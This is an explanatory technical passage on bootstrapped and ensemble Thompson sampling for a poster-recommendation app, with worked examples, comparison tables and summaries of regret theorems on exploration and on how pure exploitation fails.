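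For one customer's short session, however, refitting takes less computation. Over twenty rounds it processes 210 answers, or 2,100 if each fit needs ten passes through the data, while the 1,000-member ensemble needs about 10,000 updates. The coin-flip scheme is more useful for a model that all the shop's customers share. Its members don't depend on one another, so the work is also easy to divide among several computers. However, a small ensemble may contain no member that ranks the best candidate first.

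Other random weights work in the same way. *Efficient Online Bootstrapping for Large Scale Learning* (2013) draws a weight of 0, 1, 2 or more for each new answer in each model, using a Poisson distribution with mean 1. When there are many answers, these weights closely imitate the number of copies an answer receives in Efron's method. Each new answer updates about 63% of the models, compared with half for coin flips and all of them for exponential weights.

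All these schemes treat the answers as independent, which is questionable when one model learns from many people. Fifty answers from one enthusiastic customer are weaker evidence about customers in general than one answer from each of fifty customers. Eckles and Kaptein (2019), in *Bootstrap Thompson Sampling and Sequential Decision Problems in the Behavioral Sciences*, adapt the method to repeated observations of the same person. One way is to flip a single coin per customer for each ensemble member, so that the member's training data includes either all of that customer's answers or none of them.

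### A worked example

Suppose the customer has given seven answers about three styles of poster. Style A has three likes and one dislike, style B has one of each, and style C has one dislike. The app adds one artificial like and one artificial dislike to each style, so A now has four likes and two dislikes, B has two of each, and C has one like and two dislikes.

With the Bayesian bootstrap, the app draws 13 exponential weights. The fitted like rate for a style is the total weight of its likes divided by the total weight of all its answers. One set of draws might look like this:

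| Style | Weights of likes | Weights of dislikes | Fitted like rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.3, 1.6, 0.4 | 1.5, 0.7 | 3.2 / 5.4 = 59% |
| B | 2.1, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.4 | 2.7 / 3.6 = 75% |
| C | 0.8 | 1.1, 0.5 | 0.8 / 2.4 = 33% |

In this round, the app proposes style B. If it repeated the draw many times, the fitted rates would follow Beta(4,2), Beta(2,2) and Beta(1,2). To find how often A wins, multiply the density of A's rate at $x$ by the probabilities that B's and C's rates fall below $x$, and add up over all values of $x$:

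$$P(A) = \int_0^1 20x^3(1-x)\,(3x^2-2x^3)\,(2x-x^2)\,dx = \frac{9}{14} \approx 64\%.$$

The same calculation gives about 25% for B and 10% for C. The other methods produce different proportions from the same seven answers:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Bayesian bootstrap, with artificial data | 64.3% | 25.5% | 10.2% |
| Resampling with replacement, with artificial data | 60.9% | 27.4% | 11.7% |
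| Coin flips, with artificial data and a very large ensemble | 71.1% | 23.4% | 5.5% |
| Resampling with replacement, no artificial data | 71.1% | 28.9% | 0.03% |
| Bayesian bootstrap, no artificial data | 75.0% | 25.0% | 0% |

These figures assume that the app resamples each style separately and breaks ties at random. Without artificial data, C's fitted rate is always zero. If the app resamples with replacement, it then proposes C only when every copied answer for A and B is a dislike and C wins the three-way tie, which happens on average once in 3,072 rounds. With artificial data, the Bayesian bootstrap and resampling with replacement give only slightly different results.

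The coin-flip scheme proposes C about half as often as the Bayesian bootstrap does. In Eckles and Kaptein's algorithm, every member starts with the same artificial answers, and the coin flips apply only to real ones. C's estimate is therefore 1/3 if the member received the one dislike and 1/2 if it didn't, whereas the estimate under the Bayesian bootstrap is sometimes much higher. This difference shrinks as real answers accumulate.

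Exploration lowers the chance of a like in the current round. Style A has an expected 67% chance of a like, while the Bayesian bootstrap's mixture of proposals averages 59%. In return, the app learns about the other styles. If it shows C, the probability that C is the best style rises from 10% to 22% after a like and falls to 4% after a dislike. But the method ignores how many rounds remain, so it would give up the same 8 percentage points in the last round, when the app can no longer use what it learns.

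### When the two methods are identical

In the example, the Bayesian bootstrap gives the same proportions as exact Thompson sampling with a Beta(1,1) starting distribution. Osband and Van Roy show that this match holds in general for like and dislike answers about separate candidates. If a candidate's starting distribution is Beta($\alpha$,$\beta$), with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ positive whole numbers, the app adds $\alpha$ artificial likes and $\beta$ artificial dislikes. The fitted like rate then has the same distribution as a draw from the posterior.

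To see why, imagine events that happen at random times, on average once a minute, so that the gaps between them follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. For style A, let the first four gaps be the weights of the likes and the next two the weights of the dislikes. The fitted like rate is then the time of the fourth event divided by the time of the sixth. Given the time of the sixth event, the five earlier events are each equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval before it. The fitted rate is therefore distributed like the fourth smallest of five random numbers between 0 and 1, which has a Beta(4,2) distribution. This is also the posterior for a style with three likes and one dislike under a Beta(1,1) prior.

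As a result, every guarantee about the regret of exact Thompson sampling also applies to the bootstrapped version in this setting. The equivalence extends to any finite set of answers, such as ratings from one to five stars, if the starting distribution is a Dirichlet distribution. Osband and Van Roy expect similar results for a much wider range of problems but don't prove them. With the logistic model, the bootstrap only approximates exact Thompson sampling.

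### Refitting the logistic model

For a model with shared features, Russo and colleagues use a random starting guess where the simpler version uses artificial answers. In each round, the app draws a starting guess $\tilde m_i$ for every weight from that weight's starting bell curve, instead of using the centre $m_i$. It also resamples the real answers with replacement. In the notation of the logistic model, it then minimizes

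$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i (w_i - \tilde m_i)^2 + \sum_j c_j \log\left(1 + e^{-y_j\, w \cdot x_j}\right),$$

where $c_j$ is the number of copies of answer $j$ in the resampled data. This is the ordinary fit with two changes: the penalty now pulls each weight towards a random guess, and some answers count more than others.

Before the first answer, the fitted weights are the random guesses, so the app explores as widely as its starting assumptions allow. After one like for a poster with a single feature, resampling has no effect because every copy of the data contains that like. The ordinary fit, which starts from a guess of 0, therefore always predicts a 60% chance of another like. With a random guess, the prediction varies. A guess of 1 gives 77%, and a guess of −1 gives 40%. As answers accumulate, they outweigh the guess, and most of the variation comes from resampling.

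### Proposals that the system generates

An app with a catalogue can score every poster and show the best, but an app that generates images or text can't score everything it might produce. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Menet, Terzić and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of proteins up to 100 amino acids long. Each position can hold any of 20 amino acids, so there are more possible sequences than atoms in the observable universe.

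The simplest method is to generate a few hundred candidates, score them with the drawn model and show the best. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) combines Thompson sampling with a search for good responses, guided by the language model itself. Generating and scoring candidates works well if good ones are fairly common among the generator's outputs. Otherwise, the app needs to steer the generator towards them.

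Many image generators turn a list of numbers $z$ into an image $g(z)$, and small changes to the numbers make small changes to the image. The app can draw one preference model, or fit one to resampled answers, and then adjust $z$ to maximize

$$s(g(z)) + \lambda \log p(z),$$

where $s$ is the drawn model's score for the image and $p(z)$ measures how typical $z$ is of realistic images. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, use an objective of this form to generate examples for a person to judge. They aim mainly to learn and use the whole ensemble, for instance by looking for examples on which its members disagree. Using one member's score instead gives a bootstrapped Thompson proposal.

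In a simple case, the score is $w \cdot z + b$ and typical values of $z$ follow a bell curve with centre 0 and variance 1. The best choice is then $z = w/\lambda$. If the drawn weights are 1.2 and −0.8 and $\lambda = 1$, the app generates an image from $z = (1.2, -0.8)$. Another draw of the weights gives another image. The draws vary more when the app is less certain of the weights, so it explores more widely.

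The setting of $\lambda$ matters because the optimizer searches for high scores, and a model fitted to a few answers may give a very high score to an image unlike anything the person has judged. Reddy and colleagues warn that with $\lambda = 0$ the results can be incomprehensible, while a high value rules out interesting examples. They show people the examples with the highest predicted scores because some of those scores will be mistakes that the person can correct. A Thompson proposal can expose the same kind of mistake when the person dislikes it.

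A long list of numbers is hard to optimize from a few answers. *SwipeGANSpace* (Nakashima, Yang and Baba, 2024) generates faces with a model that takes 512 numbers, and reduces these to between 4 and 16 directions that change the image most. A bandit algorithm chooses which direction to vary next, adding a bonus for rarely tried directions instead of using Thompson sampling. Users swipe as in a dating app, but to judge whether the new image is better than the previous one. In simulations, the bandit made no significant difference with 4 directions, but approached the target image faster with 8 and 16.

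If the generator writes text, the app can adjust the generator's parameters. *Thomas* (Truong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) trains a new preference model from a random starting point in each round and treats it as one draw from the posterior. It then trains the generator to produce responses that this model scores highly, shows the user several and records which one they prefer. The tests used mathematical functions in place of users. The same loop could use likes and dislikes if the preference model predicted those instead of choices.

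Menet and colleagues avoid optimizing against a separate model for every proposal. Thompson sampling shows each candidate with the probability that it is the best, so they train a language model to write each text with approximately that probability. Every text it writes then serves as a Thompson proposal. If $\pi_x$ is the probability that the language model writes text $x$, and the posterior for that text's reward has mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$, the training maximizes the average of

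$$\mu_x + \sqrt{-2\ln \pi_x}\;\sigma_x$$

over the texts the model writes. The second term is a bonus for texts whose reward is uncertain, and it is larger for texts the model rarely writes. Training begins with a language model that already writes sensible text in response to a prompt, since searching from scratch would take far too long. The method assumes numerical rewards with bell-curve noise, so likes and dislikes would need a different posterior or an approximation.

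Some apps can only send prompts to a generator that another company runs. In *Generator-Mediated Bandits*, Brooks, Durham and colleagues (2025) study this problem for health messages sent to people's phones. Their program learns from the features of the message a person received as well as from the prompt that produced it. To choose a prompt, it draws one model of how people respond to messages, averages that model's predictions over the messages each prompt tends to produce, and picks the prompt with the highest average. It can learn what each prompt tends to produce by generating messages in advance without sending them. A poster app could do the same by generating 200 images from each of five prompts before the customer arrives. It would then need the customer's answers only to learn their taste.

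## How well does a bootstrap ensemble represent what the system does not know?

A bootstrap ensemble represents uncertainty as disagreement among its members. If the members all give a poster about the same chance of a like, there is no reason to test it. If they differ widely, some will rate it highly and the app will sometimes show it. The members therefore need to disagree about whatever the person's answers have not yet settled. Resampling makes them disagree only as much as the recorded answers vary, and early in a session those answers may all be the same.

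### Outcomes that have never occurred

Osband and Van Roy demonstrate the problem with two options. One always gives a reward of 0.01. The other gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.02 and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is 0.02, twice as high. Without artificial data, the program has to try each option once before it can estimate anything. The better option has a 98% chance of giving nothing on that trial, in which case the record contains one 0.01 and one 0. Every resampled copy of that record gives the same two averages, so the program picks the worse option in every later round, even with a million ensemble members.

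The fix here was one invented payoff for each option, which the program redrew between 0 and 1 in every round. Osband and Van Roy ran 20 simulations of each variant. Three kinds of bootstrap generally failed to learn without the invented payoffs, and the choice among the three made little difference.

The same thing happens with likes and dislikes. *Garbage In, Reward Out* (Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2019) proves that plain resampling can have linear regret, meaning that the total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Suppose a customer likes 80% of botanical prints and 50% of maps. The app shows one of each, then resamples the answers to each style separately. If the customer dislikes the botanical print, the estimate for botanical prints is zero in every resample. Botanical prints can then at best tie with maps, and a tie-breaking rule fixed at random in advance favours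 maps half the time. At least 10% of such customers (0.5 × 0.2) will therefore never see another botanical print. Over fifty rounds, each of them loses 14.7 expected likes.

Showing each style several times before resampling begins makes this failure less common, but regret stays linear for any fixed number of initial showings. With three showings of each style, the share of customers who lose botanical prints this way falls from 10% to 0.4%. But if a customer likes only 20% of the better style and 10% of the other, three dislikes in a row are common, and the share who lose the better style is 26%. Wan, Wei and colleagues point out in *Multiplier Bootstrap-based Exploration* (2023) that random weights alone don't help.

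### When real answers outnumber the artificial ones

Adding one artificial like and one artificial dislike per style prevents this immediate lock-in. With exponential weights, these artificial answers also make the bootstrap identical to exact Thompson sampling when each style is learned separately. Resampling with replacement does not have this guarantee. Vaswani, Kveton and colleagues (2018) find in *New Insights into Bootstrapping for Bandits* that its regret can come arbitrarily close to linear even with the artificial answers.

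In their example, the customer likes half the items in one style, and the app knows the customer likes exactly a quarter of those in the other. Suppose the customer's first several answers for the better style are all dislikes. The only like in its record is then the artificial one, and the app shows the style again only if that like makes up at least a quarter of the resampled answers.

| Dislikes in a row | Chance of this run | Chance of showing the style next, resampling | Chance of showing it next, exact Thompson sampling |
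|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.2% | 4.2% |
| 18 | 1 in 262,144 | 0.26% | 0.42% |
| 38 | 1 in 275 billion | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 75,000 |

As a run of dislikes lengthens, the chance of showing the style again eventually falls faster than the chance of the run itself. Very rare runs then cause waits so long that they dominate the average regret. The theorem applies only to horizons above a number with more than $10^{34}$ digits, so this flaw is irrelevant in a session of fifty posters. After ten dislikes, resampling is even a little more likely than exact Thompson sampling to try the style again.

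Vaswani and colleagues also show that enough forced showings at the start reduce regret to the order of $T^{2/3}$, which is still worse than the $\sqrt{T}$ order of exact Thompson sampling. They recommend exponential weights instead.

### Adding invented answers along the way

Kveton and colleagues still resample with replacement, but their program, Giro, adds invented answers throughout the session. Each time the customer judges a poster, Giro records the real answer along with $a$ invented likes and $a$ invented dislikes for the same style. With $a = 1$, two thirds of the record is always invented.

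This sounds as if it should ruin the estimates, but it moves them all in a predictable way. If the true like rate is $\mu$, the average in the record approaches

$$\frac{\mu + a}{2a + 1}.$$

With $a = 1$, a like rate of 80% becomes 60%, 50% stays at 50%, and 20% becomes 40%. The order of the styles stays the same, but the gaps between them shrink to a third of their size. A designer who wants to predict the customer's actual chance of a like has to reverse the formula.

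In return, the resampled averages vary more. Kveton and colleagues want enough variation for a good style to recover from bad luck. For any unlucky record, the chance that a resample makes the style look at least as good as it really is should be no smaller than the chance of getting that record. A rough calculation with bell curves suggests that $a$ of about 1/3 is enough. The proof requires $a$ above 0.71 and shows that regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

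In the earlier example with seven answers about styles A, B and C, Giro with $a = 1$ explores more than the same resampling with one fixed artificial pair per style. It proposes A 52% of the time, B 32% and C 16%, compared with 61%, 27% and 12% for the fixed pairs. The extra exploration lowers the expected chance of a like in the current round from 58% to 56%.

The theory probably requires more invented answers than a designer should use. With $a = 1$, the regret bound contains a factor of about $e^{24}$, or 26 billion, which Kveton and colleagues consider far too pessimistic. In their simulations with ten options and 10,000 rounds, regret rose with $a$, and $a = 1/10$ did well even though the proof doesn't cover it.

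Wan and colleagues apply the same idea to random weights, a method known as the multiplier bootstrap. For each real answer, the program adds one invented like and one invented dislike. It gives all three random weights and multiplies the weights of the two invented answers by a constant $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a like rate of 80% appears as 65%. The method works with any model that can be fit to weighted answers. Like the coin-flip scheme, it can also update an ensemble without reprocessing old answers.

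Another method keeps every real answer once and adds random noise to its value. If a like counts as 1 and a dislike as 0, one fit might treat one like as 1.3 and one dislike as −0.2. The logistic model can be fitted to such values because its misfit formula also works for numbers other than 0 and 1. All the variation between fits comes from the added noise, so the designer has to choose how much to add. Wan and colleagues found this method less robust than their own, which also uses the variation in the real answers. They also note that adding noise doesn't suit models such as decision trees.

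### Neural networks with fixed random parts

A neural network can make confident predictions about posters unlike any it was trained on. If the app has shown only botanical prints, several networks may make similar predictions about those and, by chance, about maps too, even though they were trained on no answers about maps. Adding an invented like and dislike to each real answer doesn't solve this, because the invented answers are also about botanical prints.

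Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each ensemble member a second network with random weights that training never changes. The member's score for poster $x$ is

$$f_k(x) + s\,p_k(x),$$

where $f_k$ is the network that learns, $p_k$ is the fixed random one, and $s$ sets the strength of the random part. Where the app has answers, $f_k$ learns to compensate for $p_k$, so the members come to agree. Elsewhere nothing forces it to compensate, and the members keep their different random opinions.

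The random starting guess in the logistic model is a simple case of this. A member's weights can be written as a fixed random guess plus a learned part. Penalizing only the learned part is the same as pulling the weights towards the guess. Osband and colleagues prove that their method is efficient for linear models, but their evidence for neural networks is experimental.

*The Neural Testbed* (2021) compares ensembles by their joint predictions, which give probabilities for several cases at once and so reflect whether doubts about different cases are linked. These matter to the poster app because a customer who turns out to like one old map will probably like others. Adding fixed random networks to the ensembles was crucial to the improvement over plain ones. But the test favoured these networks, because they came from the same process that had generated the data. A designer who doesn't know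 which tastes are typical can't match the random networks to them so well.

### Small ensembles that get stuck

A fixed ensemble can miss a style that the full bootstrap distribution would sometimes propose. In the example with three styles, the Bayesian bootstrap ranks C first in 10.2% of fits. The chance that no fit ranks C first is 34% with ten independent fits and 4% with thirty. An app that refits in every round can still propose C in the next round, but if no member of a fixed ensemble ranks C first, the app can't propose it until answers about A or B lower those styles below C in at least one member.

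Eckles and Kaptein simulated a choice between one option that succeeds 50% of the time and nine that succeed 40% of the time. They tried ensembles of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 members, and one that was effectively infinite. With very few members, such as ten, the program could get stuck on an inferior option, and in the worst case its regret grew linearly. Large ensembles performed much like the infinite one.

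Eckles and Kaptein also ran 1,000 simulations of a million rounds each, with 10 or 100 options. The infinite ensemble closely matched exact Thompson sampling. With 1,000 members and the larger gap of 10 percentage points, average regret was sometimes lower than for Thompson sampling, but only because the finite ensemble explored less, which put it at risk of getting stuck later. They conclude that a short horizon needs fewer members, since a small ensemble behaves much like Thompson sampling until it turns greedy.

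### How many members the theory requires

When candidates share features, the number of members has to grow with the number of features. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows why in a linear model, where the average answer equals a weighted sum of the features. Each member starts from a random list of weights, one per feature. If the candidates include every direction in feature space, a member's favourite points in the direction of its own weights. The answer to that favourite changes every member's weights only along that direction, so the next favourite is again a combination of the members' original lists. With thirty features and ten members, the program can therefore only try candidates in a ten-dimensional subspace of the thirty-dimensional feature space.

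If $m$ is at most $d/2$, there is a taste for which the program has at least a 50% chance of linear regret. A real catalogue is less extreme, because the best available poster rarely points exactly in a member's direction and can lead the program out of the slice. The argument shows that a small ensemble can fail badly and permanently, but not that it usually does.

Janz and colleagues' proof of low regret requires a tenth of the members to overrate the best candidate by enough in every round, wherever that candidate lies in feature space. About $d \log T$ members are sufficient. Regret then grows like $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, which matches the known bound for Thompson sampling.

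*Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026) reduces the number of ensemble members needed by redrawing all the members' random noise whenever the evidence has grown substantially, for instance when it has doubled in some direction since the last redraw. The proof then has to control the members only over the short stretches between redraws instead of the whole horizon. In a simulation with $d = 30$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the new method used 178 members instead of the 553 given by the earlier formula, with comparable regret and 30% less computing time.

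Like and dislike answers call for a logistic model. Sun, Wang and Xu (2025) cover logistic models and neural networks in *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*. They assume a fixed list of $K$ candidates that the program can show repeatedly.

| Result | Ensemble size | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Janz and colleagues, possible failure | $d/2$ or fewer | Linear |
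| Janz and colleagues, sufficient | about $d \log T$ | Linear |
| Hwang and Oh, sufficient | about $d\log d + d\log\log T$ | Linear |
| Sun and colleagues, sufficient | about $d\log T$ or $K\log T$, whichever is smaller | Logistic and similar |
| Sun and colleagues, sufficient | about $K\log T$ | Neural network |

The logistic result is useless for one customer because it requires a warm-up whose length grows like $d^4(\log T)^3$ rounds. With thirty features, $d^4$ alone is 810,000. The neural result requires the program to show every candidate once and the network's width to grow faster than the seventh power of the horizon.

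Sun and colleagues' own experiments were much smaller. Their logistic test had 20 features, 50 candidates and 10,000 rounds, including 500 for warm-up. Ten ensemble members were enough for competitive results, even though the worst case for linear models already applies when there are half as many members as features. However, even this test didn't use actual likes and dislikes, because each simulated answer was a logistic probability plus Gaussian noise.

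### What this means for fifty answers

These theorems all describe how regret grows over many rounds, but a customer may judge only fifty posters before leaving. For thirty features, fifty rounds and $\delta = 0.05$ (where $\delta$ controls the theorem's chance of failure), Janz and colleagues' condition of $2{,}000\,d\log(T/\delta)$ requires about 414,000 ensemble members. Their theorem also sets the penalty on the weights so high that the starting guess counts as much as eighty answers about the same feature, so fifty answers can't outweigh it. Under the similar settings in Hwang and Oh's theorem, the program would never redraw its noise in a session this short.

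Without the large constants, which Hwang and Oh also leave out in their simulation, the older formula gives 235 ensemble members and theirs gives 147. Both are more than the number of answers. The app can avoid having to choose an ensemble size by fitting one new model per round.

### When a small error causes a lasting loss

Even with unlimited members, the bootstrap only approximates the posterior for a logistic model. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, ask whether regret stays low if the approximation is always close. The answer depends on what "close" means. They measure the distance between the exact posterior $\pi$ and the approximation $q$ by

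$$D_\alpha = \frac{1 - \int \pi(\theta)^{\alpha}\, q(\theta)^{1-\alpha}\, d\theta}{\alpha(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\alpha$ determines which errors count most. At $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, the formula has limits that statisticians call the two Kullback–Leibler divergences.

Suppose the exact posterior assigns almost all its probability to the customer preferring botanical prints to maps, but the approximation assigns a 1% chance to maps being better. With $\alpha = 1$, the error in the choice between the two styles is only $\ln(1/0.99) = 0.01$. Yet the app will show a map once every hundred rounds forever, so its regret is linear. More exploration can't fix this, because the app already has all the evidence it needs. With $\alpha = 0$, the error of the same approximation grows without bound as the exact posterior approaches certainty, so any fixed limit on the error eventually rules the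 approximation out.

The opposite mistake is to explore too little. Suppose the posterior gives concert posters a 5% chance of being the customer's favourite style, and the approximation gives them no chance. The app then never shows a concert poster, but with $\alpha = 0$ the error is only $\ln(1/0.95) = 0.05$. If answers about other styles give no information about how concert posters compare with them, the 5% never changes and the error stays small in every round. If concert posters are in fact the favourite, the app loses likes for as long as the customer stays.

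Phan and colleagues prove that occasional random proposals fix this kind of failure when the error is bounded for some $\alpha \le 0$, even if the bound is large. The random proposals must become rarer over time but never stop. Making one with probability $1/t$ in round $t$ satisfies this condition and gives an average of about 4.5 random proposals in the first fifty rounds.

Ensembles seem to be of the curable kind. Phan and colleagues state that, for $K$ separate options, an ensemble whose size grows like $\log T$ meets the condition at $\alpha = 0$ with high probability. Their statement deserves some caution because it appears to rest on the 2017 paper that introduced ensemble sampling, and Janz and colleagues report that this paper's regret proof for linear models is incorrect.

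In a short session, exploring slightly too much loses fewer likes than exploring slightly too little. If the two styles differ by 30 percentage points, showing the wrong one in 1% of fifty rounds loses 0.15 expected likes. Ignoring a style that has a 5% chance of being better by the same margin loses up to 0.75. Much larger errors are harmful in either direction. Phan and colleagues simulated 100 rounds with a starting guess that favoured the worse of two options, and multiplied the posterior's standard deviation by 4.5 or by 0.3. Both changes led to higher regret than the exact posterior, and with the narrower one the program mostly stayed with the worse option.

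### The Laplace approximation and Ensemble++

The Laplace approximation avoids the problem of unseen outcomes without artificial data. Its bell curve starts from the assumed spread of each weight and narrows only where answers provide evidence. If the app has never shown a map, the curve for the map weight stays as wide as it was at the start.

The Laplace approximation can also be more accurate than the bootstrap when answers are scarce. In the earlier example with one feature and one like, it nearly matches the exact posterior's standard deviation of 0.91, while refitting with a random starting guess and resampled answers gives about 0.83. The bootstrap is too narrow because only the starting guess varies. Exponential weights would add some of the missing spread.

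The bootstrap has an advantage when the model misjudges the noise. Eckles and Kaptein simulated eight options, one for each combination of three on/off features, with numerical rewards that were much noisier for some options than for others. Thompson sampling used a model that assumed equal noise, so it was overconfident about some of the noisy options. The spread of the bootstrap's estimates comes from the rewards themselves. With 1,000 members, the bootstrap had earned significantly more after 1,000 rounds, even when the noise differed only moderately.

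That error is less likely with likes and dislikes. Because the answer can only be yes or no, a model that has the right probability of a like for a poster also has the right variance. The bootstrap could still help if the logistic model had the wrong form. It could also help if a model shared across customers treated fifty answers from one customer as independent, as long as the bootstrap resampled whole customers. Eckles and Kaptein's simulation tested neither case.

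Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++*, try to get more out of each member. An ordinary ensemble with $M$ members offers $M$ different models. Ensemble++ keeps one best estimate $\mu$ and a matrix $A$ with $M$ columns, each of which records a random deviation from that estimate. In every round, it draws $M$ random numbers $\zeta$ and uses the weights

$$\mu + A\zeta.$$

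Mixing the columns in random proportions gives an unlimited number of models. Li, Xu and colleagues prove that, for linear models with about $d \log T$ columns, the variance of these draws is, with high probability, between half and one and a half times that of the exact posterior in every direction and in all rounds at once. The standard deviations are therefore between 71% and 122% of the exact posterior's.

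For a poster model with thirty weights, this saves nothing. The matrix $A$ would have more entries than the 30-by-30 covariance matrix it approximates, and a computer can draw from the Laplace bell curve almost instantly. The method is meant for neural networks, where an exact posterior is impractical to compute and training many separate networks takes a lot of computation. The neural version trains one shared network to extract the features and applies the random mixture only to the last layer. It performed well in Li, Xu and colleagues' experiments, but their proof covers only the linear version.

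## What happens if the system shows only what it expects the person to like?

An app that only exploits gets answers only about the style it currently rates highest. If unlucky early answers make the best style look poor, the app may never correct the mistake.

### How one dislike can hide the better style

Suppose a customer likes 60% of maps (style A) and 80% of botanical prints (style B). The app starts each style with one artificial like and one artificial dislike. It shows a botanical print first. If the two estimates tie, it stays with the current style.

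There is a 20% chance that the customer dislikes this first print. The estimate for botanical prints then drops to 1/3, and the app switches to maps, which still stand at 1/2. After $L$ likes and $D$ dislikes for maps, their estimate is $(1+L)/(2+L+D)$. The app goes back to botanical prints only if this falls below 1/3, which requires

$$D - 2L \ge 2.$$

The quantity $D-2L$ is a random walk. It starts at 0, rises by 1 with each dislike (probability 0.4) and falls by 2 with each like (probability 0.6). Let $r$ be the probability that the walk ever climbs one step above its present position. It does so at once if the next answer is a dislike. After a like, it is two steps lower and has to climb three, which has probability $r^3$. Therefore

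$$r = 0.4 + 0.6\,r^3.$$

One solution is $r=1$, but the walk falls by 0.8 per answer on average, so a climb is not certain and the smaller solution, $r \approx 0.457$, applies. The probability of climbing the two steps to 2 is $r^2 \approx 0.21$. The app therefore stays with maps forever with probability 0.79, and this sequence alone traps 0.2 × 0.79, or about 16%, of such customers. For other customers, the app stops showing botanical prints later, after they have liked a few. The chance that the estimate for botanical prints ever drops below 50% is 25%, so the total share of trapped customers lies between 16% and 25%.

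When the app does return to botanical prints, it usually does so right away, because the customer dislikes the first two maps. If the customer likes either of those maps, the chance of a return is only 6%. If the app never returns, the customer misses an expected 9.8 likes over fifty posters. Thompson sampling would still try a botanical print now and then.

### Why more answers don't correct the mistake

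After showing forty maps, the app correctly estimates that the customer likes about 60% of maps. It is wrong about botanical prints, but no answer about maps can reveal that. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, call this kind of false belief a decoy. A decoy is an alternative taste under which one inferior candidate has its true like rate but is the best choice. Here the decoy is the taste of a customer who likes 60% of maps and a third of botanical prints.

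For any finite list of possible tastes, Slivkins and colleagues prove that exploitation avoids linear regret exactly when the true taste has no decoy. This means that the like rate of each inferior candidate is enough by itself to show that the candidate is not the best. Real shops rarely know enough for this to hold. It would hold if the app knew that the like rates for maps and botanical prints add up to 140%, because learning that the rate for maps is 60% would then reveal that the rate for botanical prints is 80%.

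Shared features don't usually help either. Slivkins and colleagues show that exploitation fails for almost all tastes when the score is a weighted sum of features and the candidates and circumstances stay the same. Of the theorems on exploitation, this one comes closest to describing an app with a single customer. "Fails" means that the app has some chance, possibly very small, of getting stuck forever, so the theorem doesn't show that many customers get stuck within fifty posters.

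*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) estimates the chance of failure for two options with yes-or-no results. It models a stream of shoppers who each read all earlier reviews and buy whichever product looks better, which is mathematically the same as an app that only exploits. The probability of failure scales with the gap between the two success rates, so failures become rare only when the two rates are close and a wrong choice does little harm. The problem persists when shoppers start from Beta distributions, as the poster app does.

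Showing each style several times before exploitation begins protects less than it seems to. After five showings of each style, there is a 14% chance that the customer has liked more maps than botanical prints, which is enough for the system to rank maps first. The chance that the customer has disliked all five botanical prints is only 1 in 3,125. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) summarizes recent theory as showing that, with separate options, there is typically a positive chance of failure, and that failures remain substantially likely even with many starting samples.

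### Candidates that the app never shows

Exploitation also distorts the data the app learns from. *A Bayesian Choice Model for Eliminating Feedback Loops* (Çapan, Gündoğdu and colleagues, 2019) is about systems that show a few options and record which one the person picks. If the system counts picks without considering what it showed, an option it never showed looks unpopular, and the system becomes even less likely to show it.

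Their model gives each option $k$ a share $\theta_k$, the probability that the person would pick it from the whole catalogue. The chance of picking it from a displayed set $C$ is

$$P(k \mid C) = \frac{\theta_k}{\sum_{j \in C} \theta_j}.$$

Suppose the app displays posters 1 and 2 together fifteen times, and the customer picks poster 1 ten times and poster 2 five times. The app never displays poster 3. If it starts with one imaginary pick for each poster, the two ways of counting give these average shares:

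| Poster | At the start | Counting picks only | Allowing for what the app displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 61% | 43% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 24% |
| 3 | 33% | 6% | 33% |

The fifteen picks show only how posters 1 and 2 compare, so the model of Çapan and colleagues keeps its starting estimate for poster 3. They handle refusals by adding a dummy option to every display, which counts as picked when the person chooses nothing.

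An app that records likes and dislikes avoids the false 6% as long as it updates each poster's estimate only from relevant answers. A program that counts every poster without a like as disliked makes the mistake in full. Even with fair estimates, an app that can propose only one poster would keep choosing poster 1, at 43%, and poster 3 would stay at 33% indefinitely. Çapan and colleagues therefore combine their model with Thompson sampling.

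The problem is worse when people are still discovering their own taste. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a person who rejects a recommendation only when some other option they have tried is clearly better. A customer who has seen only maps would accept every map, and the app would count each acceptance as a success. The paper's remedy is to recommend each category repeatedly until the person rejects it. Learning is still slow, since cutting the risk of a wrong final choice from 10% to 1% takes about ten times as many rounds, compared with about twice as many when the system has data on how much the person enjoyed each item.

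### When circumstances vary

Strong results nevertheless support exploitation, mostly for systems that face a new situation in every round. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) considers a program that chooses between two options, such as two treatments, for each new person. The program observes a list of facts $x$ about the person and learns separate weights for each option. If the facts vary enough, the program's regret with exploitation grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, which is as slow as any method can guarantee. The result also covers yes-or-no outcomes with a logistic model.

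The condition is that for every direction $u$, the matrix

$$\mathbb{E}\big[x x^{\top}\,\mathbf{1}\{x \cdot u \ge 0\}\big]$$

has a smallest eigenvalue above some fixed positive number. Take $u$ to be the difference between the program's current weights for the two options. The condition then guarantees that each option looks better for a fair share of people, and that these people differ from one another in every respect the model uses. Both options keep collecting informative answers, whatever mistakes the current weights contain.

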